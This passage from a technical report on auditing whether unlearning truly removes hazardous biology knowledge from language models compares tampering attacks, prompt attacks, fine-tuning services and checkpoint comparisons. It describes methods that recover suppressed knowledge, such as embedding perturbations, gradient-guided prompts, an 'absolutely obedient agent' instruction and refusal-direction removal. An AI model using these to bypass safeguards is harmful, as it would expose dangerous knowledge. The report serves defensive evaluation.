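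### Resistance that comes from damage

TAR resisted attacks much better than the rest. During training, it repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 16 steps, and it adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack fails. The model must therefore do badly on the forbidden topic both at its current weights and at the weights an attacker could reach in a few steps. This training probably also disrupts processing that biology questions share with ordinary language. The quality of the model's written answers fell from 0.78 to 0.12.

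Che and colleagues rank unlearning methods by how much targeted knowledge the model loses minus how much general ability it loses. TAR lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 0.42 and a weighted average of three general benchmarks by about 0.38. Dividing the difference by 0.45 gives a score of 0.09, compared with 0.96 for representation rerouting. Poor fluency cannot fully explain TAR's resistance to tampering, because the GradDiff model's text was just as poor and tampering still restored 93 per cent of the lost accuracy.

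The damage appeared in more than one implementation. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that TAR's own developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. About 8 percentage points of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

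Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, found that RMU applied to Llama-3-8B stayed at 0.28 on WMDP-Bio under their best prompt attack. They also wrote 100 safe questions on closely related biology. The original model answered all of them correctly, but the RMU model scored 0.26, about what guessing would give. An auditor who finds that a model resists every attack should therefore check how well it can still answer harmless biology questions.

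### How activation and embedding perturbations work

A language model first turns each token in a prompt into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. A prompt can only produce the embeddings of tokens in the model's fixed vocabulary. An auditor with access to the model's internals can enter any list of numbers, including ones that correspond to no token.

Che and colleagues used the sentence that introduces every WMDP-Bio question as the place for the attack. They looked for one small change $\delta$ to the numbers representing that sentence that would make the correct answers as probable as possible:

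$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le r}\; -\sum_i \log p\,(y_i \mid x_i,\, h + \delta)$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ is its correct answer, and $r$ limits the size of the change $\delta$. The unaltered values $h$ are the embeddings in the embedding attack and the activations at layer 5 in the latent attack. The attackers can use gradients to improve $\delta$ directly, whereas a search for prompts has to try one token swap after another. They used 64 held-out questions to find $\delta$ and then kept it fixed. The weights never change, so if accuracy rises across many new questions, the model was probably already storing much of what it needed to answer them.

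Chen and colleagues perturb activations without needing gradients or correct answers. For a question such as "Who are Harry Potter's best friends?", they add random noise to the embeddings of the name, run the model on several noisy versions and record the activations at each layer. They subtract the average of these activations from those for the original question, then add the difference back into the layers while the model writes its answer. They adapt the procedure from work on refusal, in which researchers find the direction in a model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests and use it to make refusals less likely.

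Its results were mixed, as measured by how much of the reference answer appeared, in order, in the model's reply. On a Llama-3 model trained with gradient ascent to forget 30 famous people, the score rose from 0.27 to 0.54, while the best prompt-based method reached 0.44. On the Harry Potter model, the score rose only from 0.57 to 0.65, while instructing the model to act as an absolutely obedient agent gave 0.78. The original model scored 0.97. When a developer has trained a model to decline a topic, a blunt instruction may be enough, and access to the model's internals adds little.

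Reading activations without changing them also gives uneven results. The *logit lens* converts a middle layer's activations into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested it on two variants of unlearning that steer internal representations. The logit lens recovered knowledge from the middle layers of one variant and from no layer of the other, although attacks that changed the weights often brought both close to their original accuracy. A developer that offers activations instead of weights therefore gives an auditor considerably less ability to detect remaining knowledge.

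### What tampering predicts about prompts

Customers who can use a model only through an *API*, an interface that accepts queries and returns answers, cannot change its activations. Perturbing the activations might still help an auditor judge what those customers could extract, if the models most vulnerable to perturbation are also the most vulnerable to prompt attacks. Che and colleagues found this pattern across their 65 models. Success with embedding attacks, latent attacks, pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text all correlated with success by prompt attacks that had not been used in the tampering. Three underlying factors accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in success across all eleven attacks, which suggests that the attacks exploit related weaknesses.

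Such correlations could help an auditor estimate the effect of prompts nobody has thought of yet, though including tampering attacks improved predictions only modestly. Che and colleagues predicted how well the most successful prompt attack would work from the results of four other attacks. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering attacks. Including tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions for the average prompt attack.

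A harder test used a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute that only the co-authors who worked there knew. The correlations weakened, and only pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text still clearly tracked the attack's success. The other tampering attacks also poorly predicted results on the institute's own biology questions. The two tests that held up both change the weights, so for a model behind an API, the evidence that perturbing activations can stand in for unknown prompts is weak.

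Che and colleagues also claim that fine-tuning gives a *conservative* estimate, meaning one at least as high as what prompts can achieve. The better of their two types of fine-tuning on biology matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning matched or beat the institute's secret attack on 60. On the other five, an auditor who treated the fine-tuning result as an upper limit would have underestimated what the secret attack could achieve.

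A further experiment also limits this claim. It tested nine models, eight of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and found that Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack, often did better than tampering. Fine-tuning is a demanding test, but it doesn't guarantee an upper limit on how well other attacks can do.

### Larger models and newer methods

Diamant and colleagues came closest to isolating the value of gradients. They tested five unlearning methods with three attacks that all worked through prompts. One attack, an improved GCG, used gradients to find its prompts, and the other two used only queries. On Llama-3-8B with a method called OrthoGrad, biology accuracy was 0.27 without an attack, 0.62 with the gradient-guided prompt and 0.25 with either of the others. On that model, the gradient-guided attack succeeded against four of the five methods, and the query-only attacks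 succeeded against none. The gradient-guided attack failed only against RMU, which had also removed the model's knowledge of safe biology.

On another base model, Zephyr-7B, the order reversed for ELM. A multi-turn conversation raised accuracy from 0.27 to 0.54, while the gradient-guided prompt reached 0.49. Putting a few ordinary school and college biology questions with their answers before the test question raised accuracy to 0.56. This recovered about three quarters of the original above-chance knowledge and required only query access.

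Some of the reported gap between prompts and tampering may therefore reflect weak prompting. *REBEL* (2026) supports this with an evolutionary search for prompts. On unlearned models with a billion weights, standard prompts scored close to chance on WMDP, while the evolved prompts recovered knowledge. However, an optimised prompt can also overstate what a model retained, because the prompt itself can supply hints. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), a prefix tuned on seven questions raised a base model's score on WMDP-Bio from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent.

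Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, object that Che and colleagues scored only multiple-choice answers. Fan's group compared twelve methods and also graded free-form replies. One model was unlearned with NPO, which trains the model to treat the forget-set answers as bad examples. Asked about the risks of synthesising viruses, it chose the wrong letter, and when asked to write an answer, it repeated a meaningless string. A multiple-choice test would have counted this as forgetting. The main finding, that further training on the forget set brings knowledge back, still held on both measures.

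They found that resistance to prompt attacks tracked resistance to retraining on the forget set more closely than resistance to fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. Che and colleagues found the reverse for the secret attack. Until someone explains the difference, an auditor would do better to run both kinds of fine-tuning.

Fan and colleagues also tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. After 100 steps of training on the forget set, the RMU version's WMDP score rose from 0.32 to 0.79 and the NPO version's from 0.36 to 0.69. They report no prompt attack on this model, so the results show that tampering works on a model with 14 billion weights, but not how much better it works than prompts.

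Above that size, the evidence concerns refusal rather than unlearning. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned models on 64 harmful examples and scored their replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1. Larger models were no better protected, with Llama-3-70B scoring 0.93 against 0.83 for its 8-billion-weight counterpart, and Qwen3-32B scoring 0.86 against 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. In the same study, embedding attacks on models with 7 to 8 billion weights did comparatively little harm, which again suggests that changing weights recovers more than changing activations.

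Developers of newer unlearning methods aim to close the gap. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that earlier work recovered more than 88 per cent of supposedly unlearned knowledge through further training, which is similar to most of the tampering figures in the table. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) confirms that plain NPO on Zephyr-7B is highly vulnerable, and reports that an added training term prevents the recovery. If that result holds, the gap is a property of particular methods rather than of unlearning in general.

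So far, the evidence for the method comes from its own developers, who attacked it by fine-tuning on samples from the forget set. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* gives a reason to test other attacks too. It examines three downloadable models, some with safeguards meant to survive harmful fine-tuning, and finds that those safeguards remain brittle when an attacker removes the model's internal representation of refusal or writes the start of its reply. The study concerns refusal, but an auditor checking a new unlearning method has the same reason to ask for access to activations as well as the right to fine-tune.

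### Whether tampering is a fair test of a closed model

A company that keeps its weights private can object that its customers can't tamper with the model. API users can't prune it or edit layer 5, so a score of 0.66 after fine-tuning describes a danger they can't create. Diamant and colleagues' results give this objection some support. The query-only attacks mostly failed, so they conclude that models are "relatively safe without full access".

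In the talk *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025), who co-wrote the 65-model study, replies that a cautious evaluator should fine-tune even a closed model. Testers find only some of the prompts that work, so their best result is a lower limit on what users could achieve, and fine-tuning usually gives a higher figure. Che and colleagues compare this precaution to structural engineering, where buildings must withstand loads several times greater than those they will carry.

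The comparison is only partly apt, because engineers know roughly how the test load relates to the real one, while nobody knows how much more knowledge tampering recovers than the most effective prompt could. The measured ratio also varies by unlearning method. Tampering exposed nearly 14 times as much above-chance knowledge as prompts did for representation rerouting, but only about 3.6 times as much for RMU. If fine-tuning recovers almost nothing and the model is otherwise intact, that is good evidence that prompts will fail too, subject to the exceptions in the secret test. If fine-tuning recovers a great deal, the auditor has learned little about how likely customers are to recover the knowledge with prompts. This has been the result for nearly every method that kept the model useful.

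The appropriate test depends largely on what the company has claimed. If it says only that its customers cannot obtain the knowledge, the objection is reasonable, and prompt attacks deserve most of the auditor's effort, preferably with gradients to help find them. If it says that it removed the knowledge, the claim is about the weights, even if customers never have access to them. Tampering also matters if the weights could leak or the company sells fine-tuning as a service, because outsiders could then carry out some form of it. For representation rerouting, the score of 0.66 refutes a claim of removal, but 0.28 remains the better estimate of what customers could get from the prompts tried so far.

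## Whether a fine-tuning service can replace access to the weights

Fine-tuning usually brought back more knowledge than any other test in these experiments, and an auditor doesn't need to hold the weights to fine-tune a model. A developer can offer a *fine-tuning API*, where the auditor uploads training text, the developer's servers train a copy of the model on it, and the auditor questions that copy. On current evidence, a well-designed service could replace access to the weights for most relearning audits, but the services on sale in late 2026 could not, mainly because they don't include the newest models.

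### How a relearning audit works

1. The auditor writes test questions on the removed topic and scores the model before any training.
2. It chooses the training text, which can be part of the removed material, harmless text from a neighbouring field, or text on something unrelated.
3. It fine-tunes the model, saving a copy at regular intervals, and scores each copy on the test questions.
4. It repeats the training with other texts, learning rates and numbers of steps.
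5. It puts a comparison model through the same runs, to see how much of any improvement comes from the training text itself.
6. It reports the highest score, along with the settings and the amount of training that produced it.

Researchers often use a single fine-tuning setting. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gives every unlearned model the same five passes over 50 documents from the forget set, at one learning rate. This is a fair way to rank unlearning methods, but the paper acknowledges that "a stronger attack would recover more from every checkpoint". A regulator deciding about one model needs to know how much knowledge a determined attempt can recover, so the auditor has to vary the settings.

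Reporting only the highest score from many runs biases the result upward. On 157 questions with four options each, the score of a model that only guesses varies with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. The best of several dozen such scores could easily be five points above the expected 25 per cent, even though the model has recovered nothing. The comparison model therefore needs as many runs as the model under test.

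### Telling recovery from teaching

Training a model on certain facts will raise its score on questions about them, whether or not it already contained that knowledge. *BLADE* (2026), which presents a newer unlearning method, fine-tunes its models for one pass over the forget set of TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts. It reports that this attack weakens the unlearning achieved by both its own method and a rival called PDU. But a model that had never been trained on the facts would also have improved. To judge from the speed of recovery whether the knowledge had been removed, the auditor would need to know how quickly a model without it would learn the same facts.

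Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid the problem by training on some of the removed facts and testing on others. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the fact is that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The procedure has fully removed the fact if and only if

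$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Deeb and Roger estimate this indirectly. They split the removed facts at random into a set $T$ for training and a set $V$ for testing, chosen so that knowing the facts in $T$ doesn't help anyone guess those in $V$. If training on $T$ raises the score on $V$, the extra answers must have come from the weights. The test relies on the unlearning procedure having suppressed both sets in a similar way, so that reversing the suppression for $T$ also reverses it for $V$.

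They ran it mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Three of their datasets covered knowledge from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP with less overlap between questions. For each dataset they trained on 628 questions and tested on another 157. They tried six learning rates, scored the model after each of six passes, and repeated everything with a second choice of $V$. Their measure is the recovery rate:

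$$\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

The recovery rate, which is accuracy after further training divided by the original model's accuracy, exceeded 88 per cent for RMU, GradDiff and training on wrong answers, in versions that lost no more than 5 per cent of their accuracy on retained knowledge. The rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because it counts lucky guesses. For instance, if the original model scored 70 per cent and guessing alone would score 25 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean that about 81 per cent of the above-chance knowledge came back. Stronger unlearning did not do much to prevent recovery. On the dataset of years, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25 per cent, and further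 training still restored most of the forgotten answers.

These figures describe methods from 2024. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* has since used the same test on the cyber questions in WMDP. It found that unlearning mostly changed the directions along which the model's activations vary most, and that further training restored those directions more than the others. Che and colleagues, whose experiments did not separate the facts as this test does, reversed most unlearning within a few training steps. Some newer methods resist such reversal better in their developers' own tests.

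Deeb and Roger found one exception. They fine-tuned the model on invented birthdays and then applied unlearning. RMU again left most of the knowledge recoverable, but the recovery rate was below 35 per cent for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2 per cent accuracy after the same training, so these two methods had left little to recover. A developer who demonstrates a removal method on facts only just added to a model may therefore overstate how well the method works. The auditor should insist on a test with knowledge from pretraining, although the evidence for this concern comes from a single dataset.

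They also checked that the test can detect knowledge known to be present. They fine-tuned only the first half of a model's layers on birthdays, until it answered 98 per cent correctly, and then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the knowledge remained in the first half. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the birthdays it targeted to 35 per cent, while accuracy on the birthdays the model was meant to keep was 82 per cent. Training on some of the targeted birthdays brought accuracy on the other targeted birthdays back to 83 per cent.

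A low score on this test does not prove that the knowledge was removed. If a method suppressed each fact in a different part of the network, recovering some facts might not recover the rest. The test also requires facts that are independent of one another, and Deeb and Roger concede that it cannot cover a capability such as coding. This is a serious limitation in biology, where a regulator may worry less about isolated facts than about help with troubleshooting an experiment. The auditor also needs to know that training on $T$ does not teach $V$, which is easy to check with invented birthdays but hard with real virology. Models trained on filtered data could serve as controls.

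### What a service may restrict

If an auditor recovers most of the knowledge through a limited fine-tuning service, that refutes the claim of removal as thoroughly as recovering it with access to the weights would. The service's limits matter when the auditor recovers little, because the removal could have succeeded or the test could have been too weak.

Google's tuning service for its Gemini models has such limits. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, customers supply their own data and can adjust a few settings. The table compares these options with what an auditor could do with the weights, and summarizes the evidence on whether each difference affects recovery.

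| Choice open to an auditor with the weights | Gemini tuning service | Does it change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Any training text | Customer's own examples | Yes |
| No filter on the training text | No setting listed | Probably, but no direct comparison |
| Low-rank or full updates | Low-rank only, adjustable size | Sometimes, and low-rank can recover more |
| Any loss function | No setting listed | Yes for which words count; little evidence on custom functions |
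| Any learning rate and number of steps | Multiple of a recommended rate; number of passes | Yes |
| Copies saved at any step | Intermediate copies available | Yes for measuring speed; no direct comparison for the highest score |
| Pruning and quantization | No setting listed | Yes for some models |
| Certainty about which model is being trained | Model name | No experiment, but the audit depends on it |

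*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on sentences built like those in the forget set brought back more of the removed knowledge than training on sentences that shared only the set's topic. An auditor therefore needs control over the wording of the training text as well as its subject. A service's filters could also weaken the test. If they dropped some of the auditor's virology examples and the service didn't report it, the auditor might mistake the resulting low score for removal. Charnock and colleagues specify *unfiltered* fine-tuning in their list of access methods.

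The restriction to low-rank updates looks severe but seems to matter less. In *low-rank* fine-tuning, the original weights stay fixed and the service trains a small addition to them, often called an adapter. For a table of weights $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the new weights are

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. With $d = 4096$ and $r = 16$, the service trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8 per cent. Yet *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that low-rank training recovered forgotten knowledge faster and more effectively than training all the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* found the same internal pattern of recovery with full training and with $r$ anywhere from 8 to 64. Che and colleagues saw the two kinds of training perform differently from model to model, and took the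 better result as the worst case. An auditor should ask for both, but a service that offers only adapters can still support a demanding test.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish grey-box from white-box fine-tuning by whether it allows a custom loss function. That distinction may matter less for relearning audits than the labels imply, because the recovery rates above 88 per cent came from ordinary training. Deeb and Roger did find that recovery depends on which words count towards the loss. For multiple-choice questions, they recovered the most when the loss covered the question, the answer's letter and its text, rather than the letter alone or the letter and text. A service could offer that choice as a setting, without letting customers write their own loss functions.

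Control over the learning rate and the length of training is harder to give up. Deeb and Roger tested a model protected by RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After searching extensively over learning rates and numbers of passes through the training data, they reached the same accuracy as by fine-tuning the original model. An auditor limited to a few settings might have concluded that RepNoise had removed the knowledge. The auditor also needs the actual learning rate to repeat a test on other hardware, so a service that gives it only as a multiple of a recommended value isn't enough.

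In Google's worked example, the service saves a copy of the model after each pass through the training data, or every ten steps. Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* says customers can resume training from a saved copy, so an auditor could extend a run while scores are still rising. But Che and colleagues found that a single step can restore much of the knowledge, and copies saved ten steps apart would not show how quickly that happened.

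Such services also don't support tests that alter the weights without training, such as pruning. Che and colleagues cite work showing that unlearning can also be brittle under *quantization*, which stores each weight with less precision to save memory. The developer could run either operation at the auditor's request.

An auditor who has the weights can compute a fingerprint of the file and compare it with the fingerprint of the model in service. An auditor who uses a fine-tuning API has only the model's name, and must trust that the training job uses the same version as the public product. The developer could substitute a different version deliberately, or connect the service to an older copy by mistake. The audit would then test the wrong model, and no other setting in the service could correct for that.

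### Worst-case fine-tuning by the developer

The developer could also do the fine-tuning itself and let outsiders examine the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train a finished one much further.

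They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce answers like those that scored highly in training. One stage rewarded compliance with unsafe requests and brought refusals close to zero. For biology, they also trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist datasets, some public and some internal. OpenAI ran four biology tests on the resulting model, which scored one point above o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on one test and below it on the other three. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for high biological risk.

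A high score in this experiment would not show that removal had failed. The training data included the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, and the model could search the web, so the score could reflect knowledge that survived filtering, knowledge from the new training or a successful search. The source hardly matters for the experiment's purpose, which was to estimate how dangerous the model could become. An auditor checking removal would have to turn off web browsing and, as Deeb and Roger did, test the model on facts independent of those used in the new training.

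Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which was about as good on general benchmarks. OpenAI had halved some biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini. After similar training to stop both models refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, and OpenAI concluded that reducing the data had no substantial effect. The models may differ in other respects, so this is weak evidence about the filter itself, but it doesn't support the claim that gpt-oss lacks biology knowledge.

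Outsiders could check part of this work. SecureBio helped to run four further tests on the fine-tuned models, which on average performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. These tests are evidence about the scores, but they do not show whether OpenAI trained the models as hard as it could. OpenAI published only a high-level account of the training and kept the fine-tuned weights private. It also tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and warned that the scores are not exactly comparable with those in the public model card. Anyone can download gpt-oss and attempt a similar attack, which outsiders could not do with a closed model, though few have OpenAI's training software or budget.

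A developer may well be better at fine-tuning its own model than any auditor, but it benefits from a low score. The auditor could ask for the training curves, the list of datasets and the right to query the fine-tuned copy. It could also ask the developer to apply the same training to a model with deliberately hidden knowledge, like the one Deeb and Roger built. If the training failed to recover that knowledge, a low score on the real model would be weak evidence of removal.

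### Services on offer in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its public fine-tuning service. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used it, and in July it excluded customers who had not queried a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new training jobs until 6 January 2027. They can use their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying models, which it will do on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. A user in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion thread from May 2026, wrote that customers could fine-tune only GPT-4.1 variants with supervised training and o4-mini with reinforcement learning. If that is right, the service did not cover the GPT-5 generation at the time.

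In 2024, Amazon Bedrock was the only managed service for fine-tuning Claude models, according to *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), an announcement from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, and one American region for it. Claude 3 Haiku was Anthropic's most compact model at the time of the announcement. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, new fine-tuning jobs ended when the model became a legacy product on Bedrock on 10 March 2026, and AWS withdrew it on 10 September, so this route to fine-tuning Claude is closed.

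Google was still expanding its fine-tuning service. It made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The same notes list three Gemini 4 models announced that month but don't mention fine-tuning for any of them, so even Google's customers apparently could not fine-tune its newest generation of models.

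The restriction to adapters is a product choice, since Google Cloud offers both low-rank and full training for open models such as Llama 3.1, according to *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. These public notices do not describe a separate fine-tuning service for auditors at any of the three companies. A company could arrange one privately, but Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators were often limited to querying models.

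### What an auditor-grade service would need

Most importantly, the service must train the model named in the claim. The developer should publish a fingerprint of that model's weights before the audit starts, and arrange for an outside party to confirm that the training jobs load the same file. The auditor should also be able to run identical jobs on a comparison model.

The service should accept the auditor's training text unfiltered, in a secured environment, or at least report every example it rejects. It should offer both low-rank and full training, and let the auditor set the actual learning rate, batch size, number of steps and random seed. The auditor should also be able to choose which words count towards the loss and save copies of the model at any step, including the first. The auditor also needs to query those copies without safety filters. The service could offer pruning and quantization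 as fixed options.

A fine-tuning service's quota needs to allow the auditor to repeat training with different settings. Deeb and Roger's search used 12 training runs for each unlearned model on each dataset, one for each combination of six learning rates and two splits of the facts. Running the same search on a comparison model brings the total to 24, and trying both low-rank and full updates brings it to 48. A service that allowed only a few jobs would limit the auditor to something like the single setting in TRIAGE. The developer should also keep the model available until the auditor has finished and someone else has had time to repeat the work.

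The auditor would still reveal more to the developer through such a service than by testing on its own machines, because its training text and test questions would pass through the developer's servers. The contract should therefore forbid the developer from reading or reusing them, and the auditor should hold back some questions for later audits.

A custom loss function is a lower priority on present evidence, but it would let the auditor try attacks that the service's designers had not anticipated. Without it, the auditor can run only the tests that the developer chose to offer. That may be enough when the model stays behind an API. Before a developer publishes the weights, however, the auditor should be able to run any training procedure, because every later user will be able to do so.

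## Comparing the model before and after removal

Suppose an auditor fine-tunes an unlearned model, raising its score on biology questions from 0.26 to 0.66. To tell whether nearly all the knowledge was still there, the auditor needs to know how well the model scored before removal, which requires running the same questions on the pre-removal checkpoint. That checkpoint is also the most dangerous file in the audit, because it still contains everything the developer tried to remove.

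### What the earlier checkpoint adds

A low score is evidence of removal only if the model scored higher before. If the original model already scored no better than chance on the auditor's virology questions, the developer would get credit for removing knowledge the model never had. To avoid this, the auditor can run the questions on the pre-removal checkpoint and drop those it cannot answer reliably.

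The checkpoint also provides a ceiling for recovery. A recovered score of 0.66 is about 91 per cent of the above-chance knowledge if the original model scored 0.70, but only 59 per cent if it scored 0.95. The ceiling should be the checkpoint's score after the same further training, as in Deeb and Roger's recovery rate.

Removal can damage abilities that the developer meant to keep, and the auditor needs the original model to measure that damage. Tiwary and colleagues unlearned facts about invented authors from models of several sizes. With their smallest forget set, the best recall of retained facts was 0.72 for a model with one billion weights and 0.99 for one with eight billion. They explain that the small models performed poorly even before unlearning. A recall of 0.7 could therefore come from an undamaged small model or from a larger one badly damaged by unlearning.

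The score that Che and colleagues used to rank unlearning methods also needs both versions of the model:

$$S_{\text{unlearn}}(M') = \frac{\big[S_{\text{WMDP}}(M) - S_{\text{WMDP}}(M')\big] - \big[S_{\text{utility}}(M) - S_{\text{utility}}(M')\big]}{S_{\text{WMDP}}(M) - S_{\text{WMDP}}(\text{rand})}$$

Here $M$ is the original model, $M'$ is the unlearned one, and "rand" stands for random guessing. $S_{\text{WMDP}}$ is accuracy on the biology questions. The utility score weights two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and AGIEval, at one quarter each and the quality of written answers at one half. A perfect method would score 1, and an unchanged model scores 0.

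The ELM method reduced biology accuracy from 0.70 to 0.24 and utility from about 0.653 to 0.620, which gives it a score of (0.46 − 0.033) / 0.45, or about 0.95. Tampering then raised the same model's biology accuracy to 0.71. Using that accuracy and the same utility figures, the score would be about −0.1. The score is a good summary of what the developer changed in ordinary use, but an auditor should always report it next to the result after an attack.

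The auditor needs the copy of the model saved immediately before removal for all these comparisons. If the developer also spent a month on safety training between the copies being compared, the auditor cannot tell which differences come from the removal. A model trained on filtered data has no pre-removal copy, so the auditor has to find a substitute.

### Comparing internal representations

With both sets of weights, an auditor can feed the same text to each model and compare the activations. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) does this partly with CKA, a similarity score that is close to 1 when two sets of activations have nearly the same structure. The paper treats a score near 1 as a sign that the forgetting is reversible and a persistently low score as a sign of lasting damage.

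Such scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compared classifiers with one retrained without the forget set. In the first three layers it examined, even the original model, which had forgotten nothing, scored about 0.9. High similarity in an early layer is therefore almost no evidence of whether a model has forgotten.

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* proposes a more specific measure. Let $Y$ be 1 if a text belonged to the forget set and 0 if it did not. Let $B$ be the original model's activations on that text and $U$ the unlearned model's. The information that each set of activations carries about $Y$ has two parts:

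$$I(Y;B) = I^{B}_{\text{uniq}} + I_{\cap}, \qquad I(Y;U) = I^{U}_{\text{uniq}} + I_{\cap}$$

The study defines *unlearned knowledge* as $I^{B}_{\text{uniq}}$, the information present only in the original model. *Residual knowledge* is $I_{\cap}$, the information that both models share. If half the texts come from the forget set, one bit of information per text is enough to sort them all correctly.

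To estimate residual knowledge, the researchers record the activations of the final hidden layer in both models. They train two simple classifiers, called *probes*, to predict from these activations whether a text was in the forget set. One probe sees only the original model's activations and the other only the unlearned model's, and the training penalises them for disagreeing. The estimate is then

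$$I_{\cap} \approx H(Y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H_{f_1}(Y\mid B) + H_{f_2}(Y\mid U)\big]$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the activations, and the terms in brackets are the average prediction errors of the two probes, $f_1$ and $f_2$. If the unlearned model's activations reveal nothing, its probe can only guess. The other probe must then guess as well in order to agree, and the estimate falls to about zero.

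The table gives the results for a Llama model with eight billion weights on TOFU, the benchmark of invented facts. Forget quality measures how closely the model's behaviour matches that of a model trained only on the retain set.

| Method | Forget quality | Unlearned knowledge (bits) | Residual knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| GradDiff | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
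| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 1.00 | – | 0.002 |

Ranking removal methods by outputs alone can give a different order than ranking them by residual knowledge. On a Gemma model, RMU had a lower forget quality than NPO (0.56 against 0.73) but left less than a third as much residual knowledge. Residual knowledge also correlated more strongly with the success of fine-tuning attacks than a standard membership test did (0.60 to 0.71 across three model families, against 0.39 to 0.51).

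The probes can also help an auditor decide which questions to pursue. For a question about one invented author's writing style, the probes' estimated probability that it came from the forget set was 0.92 in the original model and 0.85 in the unlearned one, so the trace had survived unlearning. For a question about another author's popular book, the probability fell from 0.95 to 0.17.

The figures in bits are less precise than they look. All the methods start from the same original model, so by the first equation, unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to the same total for every method. In the table, however, the total ranges from 0.63 for gradient ascent to 0.89 for RMU. The ranking may still be right, but a regulator should not set a pass mark at, say, 0.1 bits.

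A low value is also weak evidence of removal. The study describes its estimate as a lower bound, so although a high value is a warning, the probes may have missed knowledge when the value is low. RMU had the least residual knowledge of the five methods, yet Deeb and Roger could recover most of what RMU had hidden, including invented birthdays they had only just taught the model. The two studies used different facts and models, but a probe of the final layer could easily miss knowledge that further training brings back.

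Applying the method to hazardous biology raises another problem, because the probes detect whether a text belongs to the forget set, not the facts it contains. In TOFU, both sets describe invented authors, so a probe can't separate them by topic. If the forget set were virology papers and the retain set were Wikipedia articles, a probe could probably separate them in any model that recognises virology, even one never trained on those papers. An auditor would need retained texts very close to the forbidden topic, or a reference model to measure how well a probe can separate the sets by topic alone.

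Differences between the two models' activations can also reveal what a developer changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that these differences carry information about the subject of a fine-tuning run even when the models are reading unrelated text. When the researchers added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text more like the fine-tuning data. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) extends the approach to detecting backdoors. These studies concern training that adds something to a model, but unlearning is often a narrow fine-tuning run too. If it leaves similar traces, an auditor could use them to check whether the developer described the forget set accurately, and a thief with both models could find out what the developer wanted to remove.

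### The log-probability gap

Tiwary and colleagues' audit needs only the probabilities that the two models assign to an answer. For a question $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_t$, they define

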